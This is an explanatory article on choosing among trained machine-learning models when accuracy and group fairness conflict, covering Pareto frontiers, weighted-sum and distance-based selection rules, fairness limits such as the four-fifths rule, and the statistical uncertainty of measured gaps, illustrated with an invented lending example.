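# Choosing a model when accuracy and fairness conflict: selection rules, Pareto frontiers and validation data

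## The candidate models, the two measures and the frontier

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses which of several trained models to use. Developers ordinarily pick the one that makes the fewest errors on data set aside for this comparison. But the most accurate model is often not the one that treats groups most alike. A loan approval model, for example, can be accurate overall and still reject many more qualified applicants from one group than from another. Someone then has to choose a model, either by judgement or by a selection rule, which is a stated procedure for picking one model from the measured results.

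Researchers have proposed different ways to choose a model when accuracy and fairness conflict. Some methods combine the two into a single score. Others set a limit on one and optimise the other, consider only the group the model serves worst, or show the options to whoever is responsible and leave the choice to them. Researchers also disagree on the underlying factual questions of whether fairness has to reduce accuracy and whether the available data can distinguish one model from another.

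### One project, many candidates

A candidate model is any trained model that the developer could deploy. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps. Developers usually save copies of the model at intervals during training, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a candidate. They get more candidates by repeating the training with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. They also rerun the same training with a different random seed, a number that determines things like the starting parameters.

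In work on fairness one hyperparameter gets special attention. Many methods train a model to minimise the sum

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness},$$

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are and $\lambda$ sets how heavily unfairness counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the training ignores fairness. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, tried 13 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 500, so one method on one dataset gave them 13 candidates.

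Larger searches produce many more candidate models. In a lending case, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes 891 hyperparameter settings for a decision tree, each with its own model. In the same paper, an alternative tree performed only slightly worse than the original but led to drastically different conclusions about fairness. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models for *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis* that models with identical configurations but different seeds perform differently, so the set of models a developer happens to train affects how fair the available models are.

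### Training, validation and test data

Developers split their data in three. They fit the parameters on the training set, compare the candidates on the validation set, and use the test set only to report on the candidate they chose. The procedure in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) is a clean example. It keeps 20% of the data aside as a test set and divides the rest into a part for training and a part for comparing values of $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, a final training run uses the whole 80%, and the resulting model meets the test set once. (That last run produces a new model, strictly speaking, so the test set gives the only measurement of the model that would go into use.)

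A third set is needed because every validation score is partly noise. The candidate with the best score out of thirty was probably helped by that noise, so its score is likely to be higher than its true performance. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this effect on 36,000 models across five benchmarks by comparing selection on the test set with selection on validation data. The average gain in test accuracy from selecting on the test set ranged from about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, to 2.8 points for one language model on a small reading task. In 35 of 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The ranking of model types hardly changed when all of them were selected on the test set.

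That is fairly reassuring about accuracy, but Fregonara and colleagues did not measure fairness. A fairness gap is usually estimated from fewer cases than overall accuracy, so the estimate is noisier and the inflation from searching is probably worse.

### Utility and the fairness gaps

Utility is how well the model does its job overall. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. Another is AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly drawn deserving case higher than a randomly drawn undeserving one.

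A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some chosen rate, and smaller is fairer by that measure. The demographic parity gap compares the share of people in each group who get the positive decision. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives it in counts as

$$\frac{TP_1 + FP_1}{n_1} - \frac{TP_2 + FP_2}{n_2},$$

where $TP$ counts the deserving people whom the model accepts (true positives), $FP$ counts the undeserving people whom it also accepts (false positives), and $n$ is the size of the group. If a lender accepts 45% of one group and 35% of the other, the gap is 0.10.

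The equal opportunity gap compares groups' true positive rates (TPR). A group's TPR is the share of its deserving cases that the model accepts, or $TP/(TP+FN)$, where $FN$ is the number of deserving people the model rejects. The measure therefore ignores undeserving cases. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro.

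A model can have a gap on one measure and none on the other. Suppose 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay a loan. A model that makes no errors accepts exactly those people. Its TPR is 1 in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is zero, but its demographic parity gap is 0.10. Closing the parity gap would require some wrong decisions. Whether that is a defect of demographic parity as a measure depends on why the repayment rates differ and how much one trusts the labels.

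The running example is an invented lending model. Its validation set has 1,000 creditworthy applicants, 800 in group 1 and 200 in group 2, along with applicants who would not repay. Training produced five candidate models.

| Candidate | Accuracy | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
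| D | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Candidate A rejects 160 of the 800 creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 76 of the 200 in group 2. The two TPR columns are not enough to calculate accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the applicants who would not repay.

### Domination and the frontier

Of the five candidates, D can be discarded. C is more accurate and has a smaller gap, so nobody choosing on these two measures has a reason to prefer D, however they weigh them. In other words, C dominates D. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from multi-objective optimisation, in which one option dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and strictly better on at least one.

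The Pareto frontier consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, B, C and E. From A to E, accuracy falls at every step (0.86, 0.85, 0.82, 0.78) and so does the gap (0.18, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01). Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one point and the gap by eight, while moving from C to E lowers accuracy by four points and the gap by three.

Candidate E has the smallest gap of the five, but both groups do worse under it than under A. E rejects 160 more creditworthy applicants than A in group 1 and 6 more in group 2. The gap is smaller because group 1's rate fell almost to the level of group 2's, which philosophers call levelling down. E is still on the frontier because the frontier is based only on accuracy and the gap, and the gap doesn't show how high or low the two rates are.

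The frontier depends on the axes. Zong and colleagues use the performance of each group as the axes, so a model is on their frontier when no group can do better without another doing worse. If TPR is the measure of performance, B dominates C, D and E because its TPR is higher than theirs in both groups, which leaves only A and B on the frontier.

### How published work picks a model

A frontier removes the candidates that nobody should want and leaves the rest of the choice open. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, surveyed how research on language processing makes that choice and found five kinds of rule:

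- take the model with the lowest loss;
- take the model with the highest utility, such as accuracy;
- look at a plot of the trade-off and pick a point by eye;
- take the best model on one measure among those that reach a set level on the other;
- take the model with the smallest distance to the optimum (DTO), an ideal point with the best value on both measures.

The first two are ordinary model selection and take no explicit account of fairness.

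Zong and colleagues went through 17 papers, both new methods and benchmarks, and listed the rule in each. Grouped by type, their list comes to this:

| How the paper chose | Papers |
|---|---|
| No rule stated | 5 |
| Lowest loss or best overall performance on validation data | 3 |
| Best result for the worst-served group on validation data | 3 |
| No single choice; the paper reports the trade-off | 3 |
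| Lowest validation loss or smallest DTO | 1 |
| "Optimized on validation set", without further detail | 1 |
| Best test result for each metric | 1 |

Five of 17 is a lot of missing rules for a step that can decide the result, although Zong and colleagues note that the rules may be in the published code. Under the rule in the last row, each metric gets its own best test result, so the accuracy and fairness figures may come from two different models, a combination no one could deploy. Three of the papers select models by their results for the worst-served group. This rule fits none of the five kinds in *Fair Enough*, so that classification is incomplete.

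Selection rules can also vary within a single comparison. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) selected models by hypervolume, here the area between a model's trade-off curve and a worst-case point, for its proposed method and one rival. It used the lowest weighted loss for a second rival and the lowest validation loss for a third, because computing the area at every stage of the third rival's training would have taken far more computation. Because the rules differ, readers cannot fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the rule, and Han and colleagues found that changing the rule can change which method looks best.

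In the running example, four selection rules that sound defensible lead to four different lending models. Model A has the highest accuracy, and B has the best TPR for the worse-served group. C has the highest accuracy among candidates with a gap of at most 0.05, and E has the smallest gap.

### How precise a measured gap is

All of this treats the numbers in the table as exact, and they are estimates from a sample of applicants. For a TPR of $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$. The two groups contain different people, so the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

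$$SE = \sqrt{v_1 + v_2}, \qquad v_g = \frac{p_g\,(1-p_g)}{n_g},$$

where $v_g$ is the variance of the estimate for group $g$.

For candidate B this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{800} + \frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{200}} = \sqrt{0.00021 + 0.00107} \approx 0.036.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so B's gap is 0.10 plus or minus 0.07. The true value could plausibly be 0.03 or 0.17. The margins for the other four candidates are about the same, between 0.07 and 0.08, and for C, D and E the interval includes zero. (Comparing two candidates takes a further step, because both decide on the same applicants and their errors are related.)

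Most of the uncertainty comes from group 2, the smaller group, which contributes 84% of the variance for B. Adding 800 creditworthy applicants from group 1 would shrink the margin only from 0.070 to 0.067, while adding 800 from group 2 would shrink it to 0.040. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* notes that changing one decision about a creditworthy applicant moves the gap by one divided by the number of such applicants in that group. Here that is 0.005 in group 2 and about 0.001 in group 1.

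The equal opportunity gap is harder to measure than the parity gap because only deserving cases count. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) makes this point about audits, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows it on two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, where the equal opportunity intervals are consistently wider. The second paper also warns that the formula above is unreliable for very small groups. The bootstrap, the common alternative of recomputing the gap on many random resamples of the data, is also unreliable for these groups and tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

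*Same Model, Different People* (2026), an audit study, includes groups this small. In one of its comparisons by race, the true positive rates are based on 43 and 31 hospital encounters. If both rates were near one half, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about plus or minus 0.23. The actual margin would be wider, because the formula assumes independent cases and the encounters come from only 38 and 24 patients.

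The standard error also covers only the uncertainty that comes from which applicants happened to be in the validation set. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) distinguish other sources of uncertainty, including irreducible randomness in the outcomes, error in estimating the parameters, and the choice of model. They observe that the literature on fairness mostly reports single figures without their uncertainty.

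### The frontier is an estimate too

If the points are uncertain, the frontier is too. D looks dominated because its accuracy is 0.01 lower than C's and its gap is 0.03 larger, but a different sample of applicants might reverse either difference. The frontier also includes only models that somebody trained, and another seed or another value of $\lambda$ might have produced a model better than all of them. Özbulak and colleagues therefore treat the solutions that real systems reach as approximations to a true frontier that is rarely attainable.

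Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) write in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that finding the true frontier would require full knowledge of the data distribution. They bound how far from it a designer with limited data can end up. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides an estimator for a theoretical frontier, tests of hypotheses about it, and an estimate of how far a given algorithm lies from the fairest point on it. None of the selection rules in the two surveys requires anything of this kind.

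However much data we have, we still have to choose which measures to put on the axes. With more than two groups, "the gap" is ambiguous, and Han and colleagues list nine ways of turning the results for several groups into one number. For example, with four groups, one model might have TPRs of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.65, and another 0.80, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.68. The second model is fairer by the difference between the best and worst group (0.12 against 0.15), but the first is fairer by the average distance from the mean (0.056 against 0.060).

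The choice of utility measure can matter even more. Zhao and Ng tested 11 values of $\lambda$ on FLCHAIN, a dataset of 7,874 people, with a model that predicts survival over time. They measured fairness by the average difference between predictions for similar people rather than by a gap between groups, but the frontier works the same way. When they measured utility by the C-index, which reflects how well the model orders people by risk, six of the 11 settings were on the frontier. When they used the integrated Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted survival probabilities, only $\lambda = 300$ was. That setting had both the best fairness and the best Brier score, so under this measure there was no trade-off among these candidates.

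On ROSSI, a dataset about rearrest, the same kind of model gave the reverse, with one setting on the frontier by the C-index and six by the Brier score. Some of that reversal may be noise, because Zhao and Ng drew the frontier on a test set of only about 86 of ROSSI's 432 people. For one type of model on a third dataset, the two measures agreed completely.

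## Combining accuracy and fairness into one score

The simplest way to choose between A, B, C and E is to combine the two measures into one score and take the candidate with the best score. A program can then make the choice, which matters when there are thousands of candidates or when the choice recurs throughout training. Early stopping, for instance, keeps the checkpoint with the best validation results, so it needs a formula for "best". Automated hyperparameter search needs one too, because it uses the results so far to select which settings to train further. A written formula also lets someone else repeat the choice and get the same model.

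Comparing models by eye, without a combined score, is difficult. Han and colleagues compare two checkpoints from a single training run of a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. With 28 professions and four groups, each checkpoint has 112 true positive rates. For paralegals, the earlier checkpoint has smaller gaps between groups but a lower rate in every group. For DJs, it has larger gaps but a higher rate overall. Ranking the two checkpoints requires some way to combine these differences.

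### The weighted sum

The most common score is a weighted average of accuracy and fairness:

$$S = a \times \text{accuracy} + (1-a) \times (1-\text{gap}).$$

The weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours accuracy. Three weights give three different choices among the lending models.

| Candidate | Score at a = 0.9 | Score at a = 0.75 | Score at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
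| B | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.890 |
| D | 0.822 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
| E | 0.801 | 0.833 | 0.885 |
| Choice | A | B | C |

One point of accuracy counts as much as $a/(1-a)$ points of gap, which is nine points at $a = 0.9$ and three at $a = 0.75$. Moving from A to B loses one point of accuracy and narrows the gap by eight points, so it lowers the score at $a = 0.9$ and raises it at $a = 0.75$. A scores highest for any weight above 0.89, B between 0.67 and 0.89, C between 0.43 and 0.67, and E below 0.43. At $a = 0.9$, A leads B by only 0.001, and that lead would be gone if B had accepted two more creditworthy applicants from group 2.

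When accuracy and fairness are weighted equally, the model selected depends on how each is scaled. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, rescale both measures before averaging them. They divide the accuracy a candidate loses by the distance between the ordinary model's accuracy and 0.5, and they divide the candidate's fairness gap by the ordinary model's gap. Another common method rescales each measure to the range observed among the candidates. With equal weights and A as the ordinary model, the best-scoring model is C on the raw measures, E under Nakamoto's scaling and B under observed-range scaling.

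Gradually raising the weight on fairness can also change the chosen model abruptly. Nakamoto and colleagues used their score to set the fairness penalties for a model that predicts which kidney patients will progress to kidney failure, with data on 67,901 people. They tried ten weights and three ways of combining the gaps of several groups, but the 30 resulting scores led to only five distinct sets of penalties. The best model cut the average gap by six percentage points, or 85%, with less than a point of difference in accuracy. When the score used the largest gap of any group, raising the weight on fairness from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90, and raising it further to 0.99 changed nothing. Yet the first increase raised the largest gap in the reported results from 0.04 to 0.06, presumably because the groups were small and the score came from cross-validation, which measures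 models on held-out parts of the data.

### Searching with the score

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, use the weighted sum to guide the search for hyperparameters. Their method, Fairband, extends Hyperband, which tries many settings with little compute and gives more to the promising ones. In its broadest round, Fairband trains 81 settings on 1.2% of the training data. It keeps the 27 with the highest weighted sums, trains those on 3.7% of the data, keeps nine, and continues until one setting has been trained on all the data. Other rounds start with fewer settings and more data. The method relies on the assumption that a setting with a good trade-off after a little training will still have one after much more training.

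Fairband can also set the weight itself. If $\bar{f}$ is the average fairness of the models tried so far and $\bar{a}$ their average accuracy, both between 0 and 1, then

$$a = 0.5 \times (\bar{f} - \bar{a}) + 0.5.$$

The formula shifts weight to fairness when the models tend to be accurate but unfair, and to accuracy when they tend to be fair but inaccurate. For the five lending models, the averages are 0.92 for fairness (one minus the gap) and 0.824 for accuracy, so the weight on accuracy is 0.55 and the choice is C. The user doesn't have to pick a weight, but I would not call the weight neutral, because it depends on which settings were in the search, including the bad ones.

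The 2020 tests covered four datasets and five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Each figure below is a test result in percent, averaged over 15 runs. The predictive measure is precision on the first three datasets and recall on the fourth.

| Dataset | Predictive measure, Hyperband | Predictive measure, Fairband | Fairness, Hyperband | Fairness, Fairband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
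| School funding requests | 53.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 87.3 |
| Income (Adult) | 99.4 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 93.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 82.6 | 79.2 | 24.1 | 41.6 |
| Bank account fraud | 69.0 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 74.9 |

Relative to Hyperband, fairness rose by 92.9% on average and the predictive measure fell by 7.3%. Much of that gain seems to come from the selection rule rather than the cleverer search. Cruz and colleagues also ran a plain random search twice, picking the final model once by predictive performance alone and once by an equally weighted sum. Switching to the sum raised fairness by about 30 percentage points on average and lowered predictive performance by about five. Compared with Hyperband, Fairband raised fairness by 35 points and lowered predictive performance by six.

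A model chosen partly for its fairness score may be much less fair on new data. On the reoffending data, Fairband's chosen models had a fairness of 97.0 on the validation data but 41.6 on the test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset and a strict limit on false positives. Hyperband, which ignored fairness, had no such drop (17.7 on validation and 24.1 on test), as one would expect if Fairband had picked settings that were fair on the validation data by luck.

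A follow-up, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), applied the weighted sum to two other search methods, with a default weight of 0.5. In *SMITE*, Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025) used the same score to choose the worked examples in a language model's prompt, so the candidates are sets of examples and the model stays fixed. They tested four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, with a weight of 0.5 throughout.

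That weight mattered. On the income data, Llama had an accuracy of 0.758 and a demographic parity gap of 0.148 with the examples that SMITE chose. With a simpler method, which takes the examples most similar to each case, it had an accuracy of 0.774 and a gap of 0.184. SMITE wins at equal weights, but the simpler method wins once accuracy gets a weight above about 0.69. (The paper lists Llama's combined error under SMITE as 0.148, which is just the gap again. The formula gives 0.195.)

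### Distance to the optimum

DTO replaces the weighted sum with the straight-line distance from a candidate to the ideal point. With perfect accuracy and no gap as the ideal,

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + \text{gap}^2}.$$

DTO selects the candidate with the smallest distance to the ideal. A candidate that dominates another is always closer to the ideal, so DTO never picks a dominated model. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds DTO into a software toolkit as a way to pick both the checkpoint and the hyperparameters. DTO also works with each group's accuracy on the axes. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses it this way to choose a baseline model.

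Someone has to choose the ideal point and scale the axes for DTO, although its lack of a visible weight makes it look more objective than the weighted sum. If the ideal point is perfect accuracy and zero gap, B is the closest of the lending models, at 0.180 against 0.184 for C. If both measures are instead rescaled to the observed range and the ideal point is set at the best observed values, an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.01, C is the closest, at 0.530 against 0.544 for B.

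Most of the change comes from moving the ideal point. DTO squares the shortfalls, so a further loss counts for more when the shortfall is already large. B is 15 points short of perfect accuracy and C is 18, but measured from 0.86 they are one and four points short, so C's extra three points add much less to its squared shortfall. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if two models are equally far from the ideal, moving the ideal towards higher accuracy favours the more accurate one. Their results table uses perfect accuracy as the ideal, while Shen and colleagues define it by the highest achievable values.

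Rescaling to the observed range can also make the choice between B and C depend on a third model, E, that neither version of DTO would choose. If the developer deletes E, the ranges shrink, the distances become 0.47 for B and 0.80 for C, and the choice switches back to B. Fixing the scales before looking at the candidates avoids this, though the scales themselves remain a value judgement.

### Frontier models that no weight selects

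Suppose another training run produces candidate F, with an accuracy of 0.835 and a gap of 0.075. No other candidate dominates it, so it is on the frontier. It is more accurate than C and has a smaller gap than B, and a lender might reasonably want a compromise between the two.

No weighted sum will choose F. Its accuracy is halfway between those of B and C, but its gap is 0.075, while the average of their gaps is 0.07. F's score is therefore below the average of B's and C's scores at every accuracy weight less than 1, so at least one of them beats it. At a weight of 1, A wins. On a plot, F lies in a dent in the frontier, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge.

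Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The fairness-accuracy Pareto front*, raise this problem about training. The usual training objective, prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times unfairness, is itself a weighted sum, so no value of $\lambda$ will make a model like F the best solution. They propose the Chebyshev score instead. It takes each measure's shortfall from its best value, rescales and weights the shortfalls, and keeps only the larger one:

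$$\max\{(1-\lambda) \times \text{accuracy shortfall},\ \lambda \times \text{gap shortfall}\}.$$

The candidate with the lowest score is chosen, which favours candidates that are not very bad on either measure. The shortfalls below are calculated with both measures rescaled to the observed range.

| Candidate | Accuracy shortfall | Gap shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
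| B | 0.125 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| F | 0.313 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.625 | 0.353 | 0.625 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |

F is the Chebyshev choice for any $\lambda$ between about 0.37 and 0.57, which includes equal weights. Every frontier model is the Chebyshev choice at some weight. DTO can also select models in dents in the frontier, because its contours are curved. F has the lowest DTO on the rescaled measures (0.494, against 0.530 for C).

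The Chebyshev score is also flawed because it ignores the smaller shortfall. A model with F's gap and an accuracy of 0.83 would tie with F at equal weights, although F dominates it. A tie-breaking rule fixes this when the model is chosen from a list, but the problem is harder to fix in training. Wei and Niethammer report that their method still often produced dominated models and that many different weights led to nearly identical models.

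Their three experiments used an income dataset for gender, the same dataset for race, and a reoffending dataset. The better version of their method found 44, 33 and 89 frontier models respectively, compared with 13, 9 and 27 for a rival method that trains the model against an adversary. The rival method also used a different unfairness term and training procedure, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the Chebyshev score.

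How much the dents matter in practice is debatable. A lender could assign each applicant to B or C at random, with equal probability, and get an expected accuracy of 0.835 and an expected gap of 0.07, which beats F. But few lenders would want to defend a loan decision made by coin toss, and without randomisation F is a real option that the weighted sum never selects.

### An argument for adding

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue for the weighted sum. The argument assigns each measure a hypothetical evaluator who cares only about that measure. Kinney argues that if every evaluator is indifferent between two gambles over how a model will turn out, the gambles should also count as equally good overall. From that condition it follows that the overall value must be a weighted sum of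 the evaluators' utilities.

The theorem does not require anyone to add up raw accuracy and the raw gap, because it applies to utilities, and an evaluator's utility can rise steeply at first and then level off. DTO with a fixed ideal point and fixed scales passes the test for definite outcomes, since ranking by distance is the same as ranking by a sum of two squared shortfalls. The Chebyshev score cannot be written as a sum with one term for each measure. Kinney allows utilities that depend on several measures at once, which would permit the Chebyshev score, but then the theorem rules out very little.

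The main objection concerns risk. Each evaluator may rate two gambles as equally good in advance even though only one of them could produce a very unfair model, and it seems reasonable to prefer the other. Kinney accepts that the objection has force when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, but replies that these evaluators are imaginary, so nobody is wronged when one of them does badly. This reply is not fully convincing, because a large fairness gap harms real people, such as the creditworthy applicants in group 2. Kinney leaves the choice of weights to deliberation.

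Even a well-chosen weight cannot guarantee that the top-scoring model meets a minimum standard on both measures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents rather than group fairness, gives a short proof that also applies here. If fairness has a weight of 0.25, a model with perfect accuracy and the worst possible fairness gap scores 0.75, while a model that scores 0.7 on both measures gets only 0.7. Such a pair exists for any set of positive weights. The paper recommends checking the minimum standards separately and using the score only to rank the systems that pass.

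### Different rules, different winners

Han and colleagues tested how much the selection rule affects research results. They applied four methods for reducing bias to Bios, a dataset of online biographies labelled with 28 professions. They divided people into four groups by gender and economic status, judging economic status by whether the person's home country is wealthy. One method, INLP, repeatedly removes information about the group from the model's representation of the text. The other three train the model against an adversary that is trained to predict the group. Adv uses one adversary, DAdv uses several that must differ from one another, and A-Adv uses an adversary that is also given the correct profession.

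Each method produced many candidates. Han and colleagues used each of seven rules to pick one candidate per method on the validation data, then measured the chosen models' DTO on the test data. The table gives these distances multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Selection rule | INLP | Adv | DAdv | A-Adv | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-Adv |
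| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 5 points better | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-Adv |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 10 points better | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-Adv |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DAdv |
| Highest fairness with accuracy at most 5 points worse | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DAdv |
| Highest fairness with accuracy at most 10 points worse | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | Adv |

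The changes in the middle rows are relative to a model trained without any bias reduction. Each of the four methods is best under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule. Some of these wins are small. Adv's only win is by 0.7, and the accuracy of DAdv's chosen models in that row varied between runs with a standard deviation of about three points. The largest differences are much bigger than this variation. A-Adv drops from first to third when the rule changes from smallest DTO to highest fairness, because the fairest A-Adv models are right only 38% of the time.

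Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the trade-off curve, which doesn't require picking a model. They plot the frontier of each method's candidates, with accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other, and measure the area beneath it. A larger area means the method offers better trade-offs overall. DAdv has the highest score at 44.5, followed by A-Adv at 44.0, Adv at 43.6 and INLP at 39.8.

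The area under the curve suits a researcher who wants to know which method is generally better, but not a lender who has to choose a model to deploy. The area summarizes the whole curve, and the lender will use only one point on it. The curves of DAdv and A-Adv cross, so the method with the larger area has the worse models in some regions, and the lender's preferred trade-off may lie in one of them. Han and colleagues also offer a partial version that counts only the area above a chosen level of accuracy or fairness, but someone first has to decide what level is acceptable.

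## Setting a limit on one measure and optimising the other

A lender who knows what level of fairness or accuracy is acceptable can set a limit on that measure, discard every candidate that breaks it, and choose the remaining candidate that does best on the other measure. The lender then doesn't need to combine the two into a score. With a fairness limit, the lender caps the gap and maximises accuracy. With an accuracy floor, the lender sets a minimum accuracy, usually relative to a baseline model trained without regard to fairness, and minimises the gap. The results below are for the lending models, with A as the baseline.

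| Rule | Candidates that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at most 0.10 | B, C, D, E | B |
| Gap at most 0.05 | C, E | C |
| Accuracy at least 0.817 (95% of A's) | A, B, C | C |
| Accuracy at least 0.85 (one point below A's) | A, B | B |

The main argument for limits is that people can declare them before training and check them afterwards. An auditor can test whether a deployed model has a gap below 0.05, but cannot test whether it reflects a weight of 0.75 on accuracy without seeing the candidates the lender rejected. A limit can also come from outside the project, such as from a regulation or the lowest accuracy at which lending stays profitable. Limits can also select frontier models that no weighted sum selects. For example, a maximum gap of 0.08 selects candidate F from the previous section.

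*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses an accuracy floor to compare its training method with nine others. For each method, it reports the smallest fairness gap among models that keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy. A percentage floor lets a less accurate baseline lose a larger share of its advantage over guessing. If guessing is right half the time, a baseline with an accuracy of 0.86 may lose 0.043, or 12% of its advantage, while one with an accuracy of 0.60 may lose 0.03, or 30%. Han and colleagues instead set their floors in percentage points.

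### The four-fifths rule

The best-known fairness limit is the US four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted it in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The rule compares groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that an employer selects. A rate below 80% of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" by the agencies as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), which means that the procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it to. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

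Employers can use the rule to judge when to expect scrutiny, but it doesn't settle whether a procedure is lawful. An employer can defend a procedure that fails the rule by showing that it is related to the job, although the law may also require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The guidelines also let the agencies act against a procedure that passes, if the smaller difference is statistically and practically significant. The guidelines cover employment, so a lender who adopts the 80% figure is using it outside their scope.

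A 10-point gap in acceptance rates can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, because the rule uses the ratio of the rates. Rates of 45% and 35% have a ratio of 0.78 and fail, while rates of 90% and 80% have a ratio of 0.89 and pass. Neither the gap nor the ratio measures errors. As Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, a model can accept equal shares of two groups while deciding accurately for one and at random for the other.

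### Putting the limit into training

Choosing among finished models works only if one of them meets the limit. Agarwal and colleagues build the limit into training instead. In the penalised training described earlier, the developer sets $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how large the gap is. In their method, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap and the algorithm finds $\lambda$. In simplified form, it solves

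$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \left[\text{error}(Q) + \lambda \times (\text{gap}(Q) - \text{limit})\right],$$

where $Q$ is a mixture of models. While the gap exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, which makes unfairness more expensive in the next round of training. Once the gap is below the limit, $\lambda$ can fall again. The algorithm stops when changing either $Q$ or $\lambda$ alone would bring almost no gain.

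The method is called a reduction because each round is an ordinary training problem in which some errors count more than others. Suppose that group 1 makes up 80% of the creditworthy applicants in the training data, and that the limit applies to the equal opportunity gap. If the algorithm raises the penalty for accepting a creditworthy applicant from group 1 by 0.05, it lowers the penalty for group 2 by 0.20, so that the total change across the two groups is zero. Wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant then counts as 0.95 errors in group 1 and 1.2 errors in group 2, and the next model will tend to accept more people from group 2. The algorithm works with any learning method that can handle such penalties. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes that the version in the software package Fairlearn needs only the standard functions for fitting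 a model and making predictions.

The output is a mixture that picks one of the trained models at random for each decision, so whether an applicant gets a loan can again depend on chance. For developers who want a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one model for each of a range of cost adjustments and choosing among them. With two groups and demographic parity, this search has one dimension. With four groups it has three, or six if the limit covers false positive rates as well as true positive rates, and they consider that too much computation.

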